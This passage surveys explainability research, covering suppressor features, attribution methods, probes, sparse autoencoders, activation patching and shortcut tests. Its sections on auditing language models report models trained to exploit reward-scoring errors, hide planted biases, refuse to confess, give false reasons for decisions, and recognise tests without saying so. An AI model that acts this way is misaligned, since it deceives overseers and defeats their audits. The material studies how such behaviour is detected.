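Haufe and colleagues conclude that methods without the SAP can't reliably serve the main purposes people have for them, including finding faults in models and making scientific discoveries. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. People who use attributions for these purposes treat a highlighted feature as one that is associated with the target. A radiologist may reject a model that highlights tissue unrelated to cancer, and a biologist may start an experiment on a highlighted gene.
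2. This inference is reliable only if the attribution method has the SAP.
3. Popular attribution methods do not have the SAP.
4. The scores themselves don't reveal which features are suppressors, because that depends on how the data arose.
5. Therefore, these attributions alone can't reliably support diagnosis or discovery.

It is hard to dispute that the methods lack the SAP, since a single counterexample proves it. But the counterexample doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Wilming and colleagues also acknowledge that real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target.

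These mistakes can be harmful when they do occur. Suppose a hiring test underestimates the ability of one group of applicants by a fixed amount, and ability doesn't differ between groups. A model can give group membership a weight that adds the missing points back, as in Example B. An auditor who sees this weight might think the model discriminates and remove group membership from it. The predictions would then be lower on average for that group, which they were not before.

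*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain. To predict as accurately as possible, the model also uses a recording from an unaffected region to remove noise. An attribution method may highlight both regions, and a researcher could then waste time looking for signs of epilepsy in the unaffected one.

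The claim that discovery requires the SAP is more doubtful. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that looking at one feature at a time can miss information that features carry only in combination. For example, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let *Y* be their product. *Y* is independent of each feature alone, but the two together determine it. A method with the SAP would have to give both features zero importance. Yet Haufe and colleagues describe a hope that explanations will reveal complex interactions between genes, which can have this form.

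### The model really does rely on the suppressor

The main reply to the argument is that an attribution is supposed to describe the model. The model in Example A relies on *X*₂, so a score of zero for *X*₂ would be wrong. On this view, the attribution is faithful to the model and misleads only people who read it as a statement about the data.

This reply is right about an important part of diagnosis, because reliance on a suppressor can make a model fail. If someone uses the model from Example A with new equipment whose two noises are uncorrelated, subtracting 1.01*X*₂ adds noise instead of removing it, and accuracy falls from 97% to 81%. If the correlation is −0.8 instead of 0.8, accuracy falls to 74%. The model that uses only *X*₁ would be 87% accurate in both cases. A model that corrects blood pressure for age will likewise make mistakes in a population where blood pressure doesn't rise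 with age. An engineer who wants to anticipate such failures needs to know about the suppressor, and a method that gives it zero importance would hide the problem.

*Scrutinizing XAI* notes that the suppressor *X*₂ is independent of the target *Y* by itself but depends on *Y* once *X*₁ is known. It is therefore also misleading to say without qualification that a suppressor carries no information about the target.

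Haufe and colleagues accept part of this. They say that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses, and that a developer might want to know this to remove unused features. They object that knowing which features a model uses doesn't explain why it uses them. The reason matters to someone looking for shortcuts because, as Clark and colleagues note, a watermark could receive attribution purely as a suppressor.

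So a non-zero score for a suppressor correctly indicates that the model relies on the feature, but it would be wrong to conclude that the feature is informative about the target. In a table of measurements, it's easy to test separately whether a highlighted feature is associated with the target. If it isn't, it may be a suppressor or part of an interaction. This test is less useful for photographs, because a single pixel rarely has a fixed meaning. Even if the test finds an association, it may not hold outside the data set.

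### Pattern-based attribution

Researchers have also tried to build the check into the attribution method. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) distinguish the signal, the part of the input that varies with the target, from the distractor, which is everything else. A linear model's weights act as a filter that cancels the distractor, so they depend heavily on it and are a poor guide to where the signal is.

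The Pattern method, which Haufe and others introduced in 2014, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

*a*ⱼ = Cov(*X*ⱼ, *f*(*X*)).

In Example A, the covariance for the suppressor is 0.70 × 0.506 − 0.71 × 0.5, which is exactly zero with unrounded values. This is because the model has removed everything in its output that varies with *X*₂.

However, the Pattern method, like conditional filling, can credit a feature that the model ignores, such as the lung shadow in the marker-only X-ray model, if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. The Pattern method is therefore better suited to questions about the data than about what a model relies on.

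Kindermans and colleagues extended the method to deep networks by estimating the signal separately for each neuron. In the image network VGG16, the directions they estimated captured more of the information in the neurons' inputs than the weights did. However, Gjølbye and colleagues say this extension has shown weaknesses on non-linear problems with suppressors.

### Reducing false positives in non-linear models

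Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal for such problems. It first approximates the model near one input with a linear model, usually by LIME or a similar method. It then measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output across training examples near that input. This is the Pattern method applied to a small neighbourhood.

One test of PatternLocal used three features, *x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d* and *x*₃ = *d*, with the sign of *s*₁*s*₂ as the target. The third feature is a suppressor, since it contains only the noise *d*. Gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP gave it substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

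They also used XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images in which networks must classify small block shapes on a noisy background. Half of the versions smooth the noise so that neighbouring pixels are correlated, which turns background pixels into suppressors. A correct explanation marks only the shapes. PatternLocal did much better than the other attribution methods when the target depended on a combination of two shapes and when the shapes could move and rotate. But for moving shapes on correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the model, did as well as PatternLocal or better. The filters did worse on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges.

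These results probably overstate how well PatternLocal would work in practice. Gjølbye and colleagues chose the settings for every method by comparing its maps with the correct answers on a separate set of images. This makes the comparison fair, but someone with a real model has no correct answers to use. PatternLocal also needs enough similar training examples near each input, with features in roughly the same positions, which is more likely with medical scans than with ordinary photographs. The benchmark counts an explanation as correct if it marks pixels associated with the target, so a method can score well by describing the data even where the model relies on something else.

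### Removing correlations before training

Suppressors work only because features are correlated. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) therefore tried removing the correlations before training. Whitening makes the features uncorrelated and gives them all the same variance. They tested four forms of whitening and a related technique, partial regression, with 16 attribution methods and three types of model on small XAI-TRIS images.

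Three of the transformations brought average explanation quality almost back to its level for uncorrelated noise, but the improvement varied considerably between attribution methods and types of model.

A technique that works in two dimensions may not work as well on images. Partial regression replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from all the others. It was the only one of the five techniques that reduced the suppressor's weight to zero in Example A, but it was one of the two least effective on the images. With many features, what remains of each one depends on a mixture of all the others, so background pixels can still contain traces of the signal.

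Whitening also requires training a new model on the transformed data, so it might help a team building a model from scratch, but it can't show what an existing model relies on.

### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe propose a repair that uses knowledge of what causes what. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The patient's blood glucose is

*G* = 85 + 0.4*C* + 40*Y* + noise,

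where *C* is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, *Y* is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. But if glucose is 130, a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate makes diabetes almost certain, while one with 110 grams explains the reading and makes diabetes very unlikely. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective.

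The error arises from treating the glucose reading as an observation when calculating the credit for breakfast. Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, instead measures how much information breakfast would provide about diabetes if someone had set the glucose level artificially. An artificial level carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets zero credit. Breakfast does help in interpreting a real reading, but cc-Shapley credits that benefit to glucose. Unlike a strict application of the SAP, cc-Shapley also credits both features in the example where *Y* is their product.

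In another simulated example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley reversed this. But cc-Shapley requires a correct diagram of the causes behind the data, which often takes expert knowledge to construct. Computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Martin and Haufe did not apply the method to images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning to put in such a diagram. The method also fits its own models to predict the target from different sets of features, so its results describe the data rather than the model someone wants to check.

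## Do a network's internals or its own stated reasons give stronger evidence?

Most attributions relate a model's output to its input. Researchers can also study the numbers a network computes in between. If the network is a language model, which is trained to continue text, they can also ask it to give reasons for its output.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching

A probe tests whether a layer's activations contain particular information. Like TCAV, it starts by training a simple classifier on the activations. To look for the technicians' marker in a chest X-ray network, a researcher runs a few thousand X-rays through the network and trains the classifier to predict from one layer's activations whether each image has a marker. If the classifier does well on new images, the layer contains information about the marker.

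The network may still not use that information. Suppose the last layer has one neuron that responds to a shadow in the lung and one that responds to the marker, and the output depends only on the shadow neuron. A probe will still detect the marker perfectly. Even without the marker neuron, a probe could use the shadow neuron to predict the marker with 86% accuracy at the first hospital in the earlier example, because the shadow and the marker agree for 86% of patients there.

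A probe can also find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to list the contents of a layer without such guidance. It is a second, smaller network that converts the activations *h* into a much longer list *z* and then rebuilds *h* from it:

*z* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *Vz* + *c*.

In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ. The second term penalises active entries of *z* (called latents), so only a few are above zero for any one input. Researchers then label a latent based on the inputs that activate it most strongly, using a phrase such as "criticism of government". Language models now write most of these labels.

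Probes and SAE labels are observations, while activation patching is an experiment. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as an X-ray with the marker and the same X-ray without it. The researcher runs the network on the first and stores its activations. The researcher then runs it on the second, replaces the activations of one component with the stored ones, and lets the rest of the calculation continue. The result is usually a recovered fraction:

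(patched output − second output) / (first output − second output).

Suppose the disease score is 3 with the marker and 2 without it. If patching one neuron raises the score from 2 to 2.9, that neuron recovers 90% of the difference.

In the two-neuron network, patching the marker neuron changes nothing, so the researcher correctly concludes that the output doesn't depend on it. Patching applies the test from the definition of reliance to part of the network instead of part of the input. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) compares probing to recording single neurons in a brain, and patching to studying what a patient can no longer do after an injury. But patching can create combinations of activations that no real input would produce, just as filling in missing features independently can create unrealistic inputs.

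### Rules for how a model should work

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) turned patching into a pass-or-fail test in *Beyond Accuracy*. The test uses a task in which a model translates English requests into database queries. The requests use synonyms for the table and column names, and the model is supposed to find the real names in a schema. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the schema has a table called *backup* with a column called *website*, so the right query is SELECT website FROM backup.

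The researchers trained two copies of a small language model, one with the schema in every example and one without any schemas.

| Training | Schema in the test prompt | Whole query correct | Names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without schemas | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| Without schemas | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| With schemas | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| With schemas | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The model that never saw a schema got 93.5% of the names right, presumably because it had learned which synonyms usually go with which names in this data set. To tell the models apart, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed only in one word of the schema. A model passed a pair if it met three conditions:

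1. Changing the word shifted the model's preference between the right and the wrong name by more than 0.4 logits (the raw scores that a network gives to possible next words).
2. Patching the activations at that word, in a single layer, recovered at least 90% of the shift.
3. The layer that worked most often across all pairs was among those that worked for this pair.

The schema-trained model passed 76 pairs and the other model 59. Habibi and colleagues contrast this gap of 17 percentage points with a gap of about 5 points in name accuracy.

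That contrast depends on the accuracy metric. The two models differ by 22 points in the share of whole queries they get correct, a larger gap than in the internal test. An engineer using that metric would not have thought them equally good.

The rules also seem too easy to pass. A model that had never seen a schema, and so couldn't have learned to consult one, passed 59% of the time. The model with the right mechanism is only about 1.3 times as likely to pass, so a pass is weak evidence about any single model. Language models tend to repeat words from their prompts, which alone could satisfy the first rule.

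The second and third rules may add little. In the earliest layers, most of the information about a word is still at that word's own position. Since the two prompts differ only at that position, restoring its activations nearly turns the second prompt back into the first, whatever the network has learned. Consistent with this, layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the schema-trained model's passes. If so, the test mostly checks whether the output changes when the word changes, which anyone can do without looking inside the network.

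The simplest behavioural test, withholding the schema, gave the clearest result. The schema-trained model's name accuracy fell from 99.1% to 40.4%, so it clearly relied on the schema. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need calibration on tasks where the mechanism is known, although the schema-trained model stayed 10 to 20 points ahead under the other thresholds they tried. Their general approach is to write down in advance what a correct mechanism must do and then test it by intervention. This seems sound to the extent that wrong mechanisms fail the test.

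### Has a model that predicts orbits learned Newton's law?

Kepler could predict the positions of planets from geometric patterns such as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits had gone beyond such patterns and learned Newton's law.

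Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. That score doesn't show whether the network learned Newton's law of gravity or only Kepler's geometry. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's geometry would have been enough.

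A probe might well have found distances and velocities in the activations, but Vafa and colleagues point out that when many descriptions of a system can be read from them, a probe can't show which one the network uses. Instead, they tested how the network generalised from a little extra training. If it already organised orbits by Newton's quantities, it should have quickly learned to predict forces. After they fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

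They then fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and tested it on five new samples. For each sample, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the model's predictions followed. They got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). For a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, they got the correct law every time.

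The comparison somewhat favors the second model. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a network that is given only positions may have little chance of working out the mass, which it needs to calculate the force. But even without the masses, a network that had learned Newton's law should predict weaker forces at greater distances, and three of the five formulas don't include distance at all.

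The same study found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. They had apparently learned just enough about the board to predict the next move.

### Audits of language models with hidden behaviours

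Researchers also run planted-pattern tests on language models. They train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, then ask an auditor who doesn't know about it to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four human teams that audited the model discovered this, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

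People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models covering 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess to them. The agent could chat with a model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

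The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone. The three best tools were purely behavioural, with success rates of 51.6% to 58.0%. Each used another language model to write many varied prompts, then collected the responses. The best one had the audited model continue plain text outside the usual chat format.

Internal tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On those models, five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by nearly 4 points. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, an SAE raised the agent's score from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the behavioural tools found the same behaviour in 15 runs out of 16.

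Part of the problem was how the agent used the SAE's results. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE revealed latents for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Newer tools describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to put an activation into words and another to rebuild the activation from those words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Agents with this tool could find the root cause of the misbehaviour in a version of the 2025 model without access to its training data. SAEs did not reliably help agents do this. The success rate with the new tool still seems to have been low. Dubach (2026) puts it at 12 to 15%, four or five times the baselines (*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*).

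The descriptions can also include false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. To check for a causal link, the researchers edited a description so that a planned rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted it back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model. This worked about half the time.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The success of a tool that reads a model's internals can depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of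 the time in these models and 16.3% of the time in further models trained on their outputs.

This suggests that internal tools partly detect traces of an unusual training process. Many of the better results also came from comparing a model's activations with those of a version without the quirk. A developer auditing a new model often has no such version.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models instead of planting it, and tested its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, a model read a short function that calculates a random number from two parameters, *max* and *min*, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names were causing it.

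AI agents then predicted whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or SAEs. On 1,294 predictions about one model, the tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

The researchers think this is because a planted quirk often shows up as something that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already. The tools' outputs tended to include both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

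These results aren't evidence against patching, because agents in the test could read activations but not change them. An agent that could change them could have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

### Random networks and rival circuits

A more basic objection is that meaningful-looking structure can appear in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random parameters. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs from trained models, both on how well labels described the latents and on how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations. A likely reason is that even a random network's activations depend on its input text, so an SAE can still find latents for groups of related inputs.

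*SAEBench* (2025) offers a partial reply. It also compared SAEs from a trained and a random network, and the trained network's SAEs were clearly better on most metrics that use known concepts. The random network's SAEs did better on one metric, which tests how selectively latents affect a chosen probe. The comparison also helps in judging probes, which were right 94% of the time on the trained network's activations and 84% of the time on the random network's. Without the random network, 84% could be mistaken for evidence that a network had learned the concepts. Heap and colleagues recommend making such comparisons routine.

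Patching has a different problem. Researchers often summarise its results as a circuit, a subset of a network's components that is enough to perform a task, but one network can contain several circuits for the same task. Suppose a network should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One route through it calculates "at least one, but not both", another calculates "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the network outputs 1 if either route does. Each route alone gives the right output in all four cases, so each counts as a complete circuit, even though the two use different procedures.

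With ten parallel routes of this kind, 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations would reproduce the network's output, much like the Rashomon effect but within a single model. Deleting any single route would change nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

All 1,023 circuits give the same output for every input, so the same inputs matter in all of them, and they differ only in how they combine those inputs. It can therefore be safe to conclude that the network relies on the marker even when it isn't safe to accept a particular account of the mechanism. In practice, though, researchers check a circuit on a limited set of inputs, and two circuits that give the same outputs on those may differ on others, just as two models with the same test score may.

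### Reasons that a model writes about its own answer

Language models can write out their reasoning before answering or explain their answer afterwards. An explanation is faithful if it names what determined the answer. Researchers usually check this by adding a cue to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If removing the cue changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

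Karvonen and colleagues used cues like this to test Qwen3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters. Its explanations were right 59% of the time about whether its answer was due to the cue. Training it on explanations from their prompt-editing experiments raised this to 68%. A stronger model that only read the same conversations was right 64% of the time. The same kind of training did not help a much smaller model.

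Planted cues may also make progress look better than it is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 points with planted cues but by only 2 points on more general questions.

To test whether a model has information about itself that an observer can't get, Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and also trained each one on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Earlier results on this question are mixed, but if this one holds more widely, a model's account of its behaviour deserves about as much trust as a well-informed observer's.

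A model may also leave out something that its activations reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. On 10 of 16 tests, descriptions of its activations indicated that it did in more than 5% of conversations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said so. But reading activations can also miss things that the model states openly. On another test, the model mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long response.

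Models that state their hidden biases are easier to audit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) covers medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often an auditor using only conversation found it, with a correlation of 0.79. A high success rate for a behavioural audit may partly reflect how often the audited models mention their biases.

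### A direct comparison

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by choosing how honest the models would be. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give their true reasons, a third to give false reasons based on other fields, and the rest to give none.

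An AI agent saw 10 of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. The table shows how often the agent was right with different kinds of extra information.

| Extra information | Models trained to give no reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
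| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The model's stated reasons were the most useful information when true, and slightly less useful than no information when false. Relevance patching, a gradient-based method that scores each field, helped about equally whether the stated reasons were true or false. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

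Zhong and colleagues also examined why the internal methods differed. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, beyond what the field's identity and value explained. It accounted for about 2% or less in the SAE scores and the other readouts of activations. Those scores mostly reflected the input, much as a probe can detect a marker that the network ignores.

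Gradient methods did best here despite doing so badly with watermarks and tags. One likely reason is that none of the ten named input fields stood out the way a bright watermark does in a photograph. The models were small and their rules simple, so the ranking might not hold for larger models.

The table allows a rough estimate of how many models must give true reasons for stated reasons to be the better guide. If a share *q* of models gives true reasons and the rest give false ones, an agent that uses the stated reasons will be right 73.1 + 8.7*q* percent of the time, and one that uses relevance patching 78.7 + 0.7*q* percent. The stated reasons are better only when *q* is above 0.7. An auditor with a single unfamiliar model usually can't estimate *q* except by testing whether the model's stated reasons correctly predict what changes its answers.

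## Which tests can confirm what a model relies on?

When an explanation highlights a feature, researchers can treat the model's reliance on that feature as a hypothesis and try to refute it. Some tests check the model itself, while others check the training data or the explanation method, so what a pass shows depends on the test.

### Altering the feature

The most direct test applies the definition of reliance to a set of inputs. Researchers run the model on each input with and without a change to the feature, and average the difference:

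Δ = average of [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the feature changed)].

If Δ is clearly different from zero, the model relies on the feature for inputs like these. Scores are better than labels here, because a marker can add a lot to a score without changing the decision.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the test for text. In one task, a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but that doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. To test for such reliance, a language model rewrote examples to remove a suspicious pattern while keeping the correct answer the same, and a different language model checked the result. The researchers then measured how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern fell.

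BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, relied on six. Neither model measurably relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although this combination had an odds ratio of 10.

An edit can mislead if it changes more than the feature being tested. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, the correct answer had changed in six, so the classifier should have changed its output for those. With images, covering a marker with a grey patch adds a patch that may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Putting the same patch on an unimportant part of the image is a useful control.

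An unchanged output can also mislead, because the model may still use the pattern that was removed. If a model reports disease when it finds either a marker or a hospital tag, removing only one from an image that has both won't change the output. Ravuru and Srivastava remove all the patterns they have found in a text at once, but the effect they measure is then only an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

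They also tested 13 word patterns in classifiers of positive and negative reviews and found that the classifiers relied on none of them. They consider this correct because such words are what the task is about, but the classifiers probably do rely on words like these. The edits presumably replaced one positive word with another to preserve the meaning, so the result shows only that the classifiers didn't need those particular words.

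### A white square in the corner

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, combines an alteration test with two kinds of map. Two small networks learned to distinguish cats from cars, using 300 training photographs of each. One network trained on the original photographs, and the other trained on the same photographs with a white square, 5 by 5 pixels, added to the top-left corner of every car photograph.

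| Network | Accuracy without squares | Accuracy with squares |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison network | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Shortcut network | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The squares in this test must have been mainly on cars, because a network that treats a square as the sign of a car could not have scored 98% if the cats had squares too. Removing the squares lowered the shortcut network's accuracy by 35 percentage points, which confirms, without using any map, that the network relied on them. Birchfield then counted how many maps had their highest point inside the corner.

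| Network and images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison network, with squares | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut network, with squares | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut network, without squares | 56% | 92% |

These results are informative because the comparison network's maps never peaked on the square. The shortcut network's peaks were therefore not simply due to the square standing out, a problem that affected many maps in the watermark experiment. A peak in the corner is good evidence that a map came from the shortcut network rather than the comparison network.

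Grad-CAM is much weaker evidence about why the shortcut network classified a particular image as it did, because it usually peaked in the corner even when there was no square for the network to use. Counting peaks can also miss slight reliance on the squares. The comparison network's accuracy fell by three percentage points when squares were present, so they may have affected some of its predictions.

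Birchfield treats the 92% as a strength of Grad-CAM, because the method detected the shortcut without the square that triggers it. This could be right if the network checks the corner and treats a missing square as evidence for a cat. But the result could also come from blank maps. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so if nothing in an image counts towards the class, the whole map is zero. Standard software for finding the highest value then returns the first cell, which is in the top-left corner. Birchfield doesn't report how many maps were blank, or where the comparison network's maps peaked on images without squares. Repeating the experiment with the square in the bottom-right corner would help distinguish the two explanations.

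*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) extends the comparison of models to whole data sets. Its method combines attribution maps over many images, ranks the image regions, and calculates how closely the rankings from three models agree, without anyone having to mark the suspected shortcut in advance.

### Retraining without the feature

Removing a feature only at test time may change a model's output just because the altered input is unlike the training data, as *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes. To avoid this, researchers can also remove the feature from the training data, train a new model, and see whether accuracy falls.

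*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test of explanation methods. For each method, researchers replace the pixels it ranks highest in every image with an uninformative value such as grey, then retrain the model. A large fall in accuracy means the method found pixels with information that the remaining pixels can't supply.

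However, retraining produces a different model from the one in question. In the earlier hospital example, erasing the marker at test time makes the marker-only model give every patient the same answer, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. If someone also erases the marker from the training images, the new model learns to use the shadow and scores 90%. That five-percentage-point fall would hide the original model's complete reliance on the marker. *NormLime* (2019) makes the same distinction, using retraining to measure a feature's importance to prediction instead of one trained model's reliance on it.

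If accuracy doesn't fall, the ranking may be poor, or other features may contain the same information. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applied ROAR to tabular data and found that the error rose almost linearly as more features were removed. With a good ranking, most of the increase should come early. One explanation the paper suggests is that combinations of the remaining features could replace most of the removed ones.

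The removal may also be incomplete. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports that networks tested on CIFAR-10 photographs kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels, selected using integrated gradients, were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that grainy maps leave parts of an object visible between the removed pixels. Smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result close to those of the best methods, so better results on the test may partly reflect smoother maps.

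The method of removal matters even more for a suspected shortcut such as a marker. Covering each marker with a grey box would put a box on exactly the images that had a marker, and the new model could learn to use the box instead. Covering that area in every image prevents this.

ROAR also takes a lot of compute. Testing five levels of removal requires training five new networks for each explanation method, and repeating the test requires more. *Improving Feature Attribution* could not report the test on ImageNet for this reason.

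### Data in which the shortcut fails

Another approach is to test the original model on data where the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the target. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, propose levels of evaluation that depend on the test data:

| Level | What the evaluation uses |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, including when someone uses a model for a new task without checking it |
| 1 | The training data |
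| 2 | Separate data from a similar distribution, such as a random split |
| 3 | Data from another period, region or device |
| 4 | Cases chosen to make the model fail, by someone with limited access to its internals |
| 5 | The same, by someone with full access |

Cross-validation reaches only level 2. Financial institutions use level 3 for important models, such as those for credit scoring, for example by testing them on data from after the training period. Biecek and Samek say that evaluations rarely reach the higher levels.

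A fall in accuracy at a new site doesn't identify the cause. If a second hospital sees patients at an earlier stage of the disease, the shadow might indicate the correct diagnosis for only 70% of them, and the accuracy of a model that used only the shadow would fall from 90% to 70% even though it had learned no shortcut. Good performance at the new site rules out only shortcuts that fail there.

Researchers can isolate the cause by keeping the model and the task fixed and varying only the shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) did this with sound classifiers whose training recordings had misleading background sounds. It compared each classifier's performance with and without the background, and concluded that the classifiers had learned the shortcut for four pairs of sounds, including birds with wind, but not for dogs with a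 clock. So planting a shortcut in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it.

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) adds a third condition. Its training images belonged to ten classes and had borders whose colour usually matched the class. The test sets had matching borders, no borders, or borders around a plain grey square. The border is the only clue to the class in the grey images, so a network that gets far more than 10% of them right can identify the class from the border alone.

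In levels 4 and 5, testers search for failures. This can uncover shortcuts that no available site would expose, but a failure might have a cause other than a shortcut, such as sensitivity to tiny changes in the pixels.

Biecek and colleagues reorganised Model Science in 2026 around four questions about a trained model: whether it works (Verify), how it works (Explore), how to change its behaviour without retraining (Steer), and how training produced that behaviour (Refine). Passing a high level of evaluation answers only the first. They want researchers to study individual models in depth and collect the findings in a shared repository.

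### Test sets built from a known rule

If people know the correct rule, they can write test cases whose answers depend on only one part of it. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) did this with a fictional law on benefits for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A pensioner had to meet six conditions, one of which was living less than 50 miles away if the spouse was an in-patient, but at least 50 miles away if the spouse was an out-patient.

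Small neural networks were trained on 50,000 invented cases, each with 12 relevant and 52 irrelevant features. They were right on 99.8% of ordinary test cases. When a case met all the other conditions, so that only the distance condition decided the answer, they were right 64.4% of the time. In the same test for the condition on age and gender, they were right 60.2% of the time.

The overall score was high because most ineligible pensioners failed several conditions at once. A model that used only four of the six conditions could score almost 99%. Networks trained on cases where ineligible pensioners failed exactly one condition scored 97% to 99% on both special test sets.

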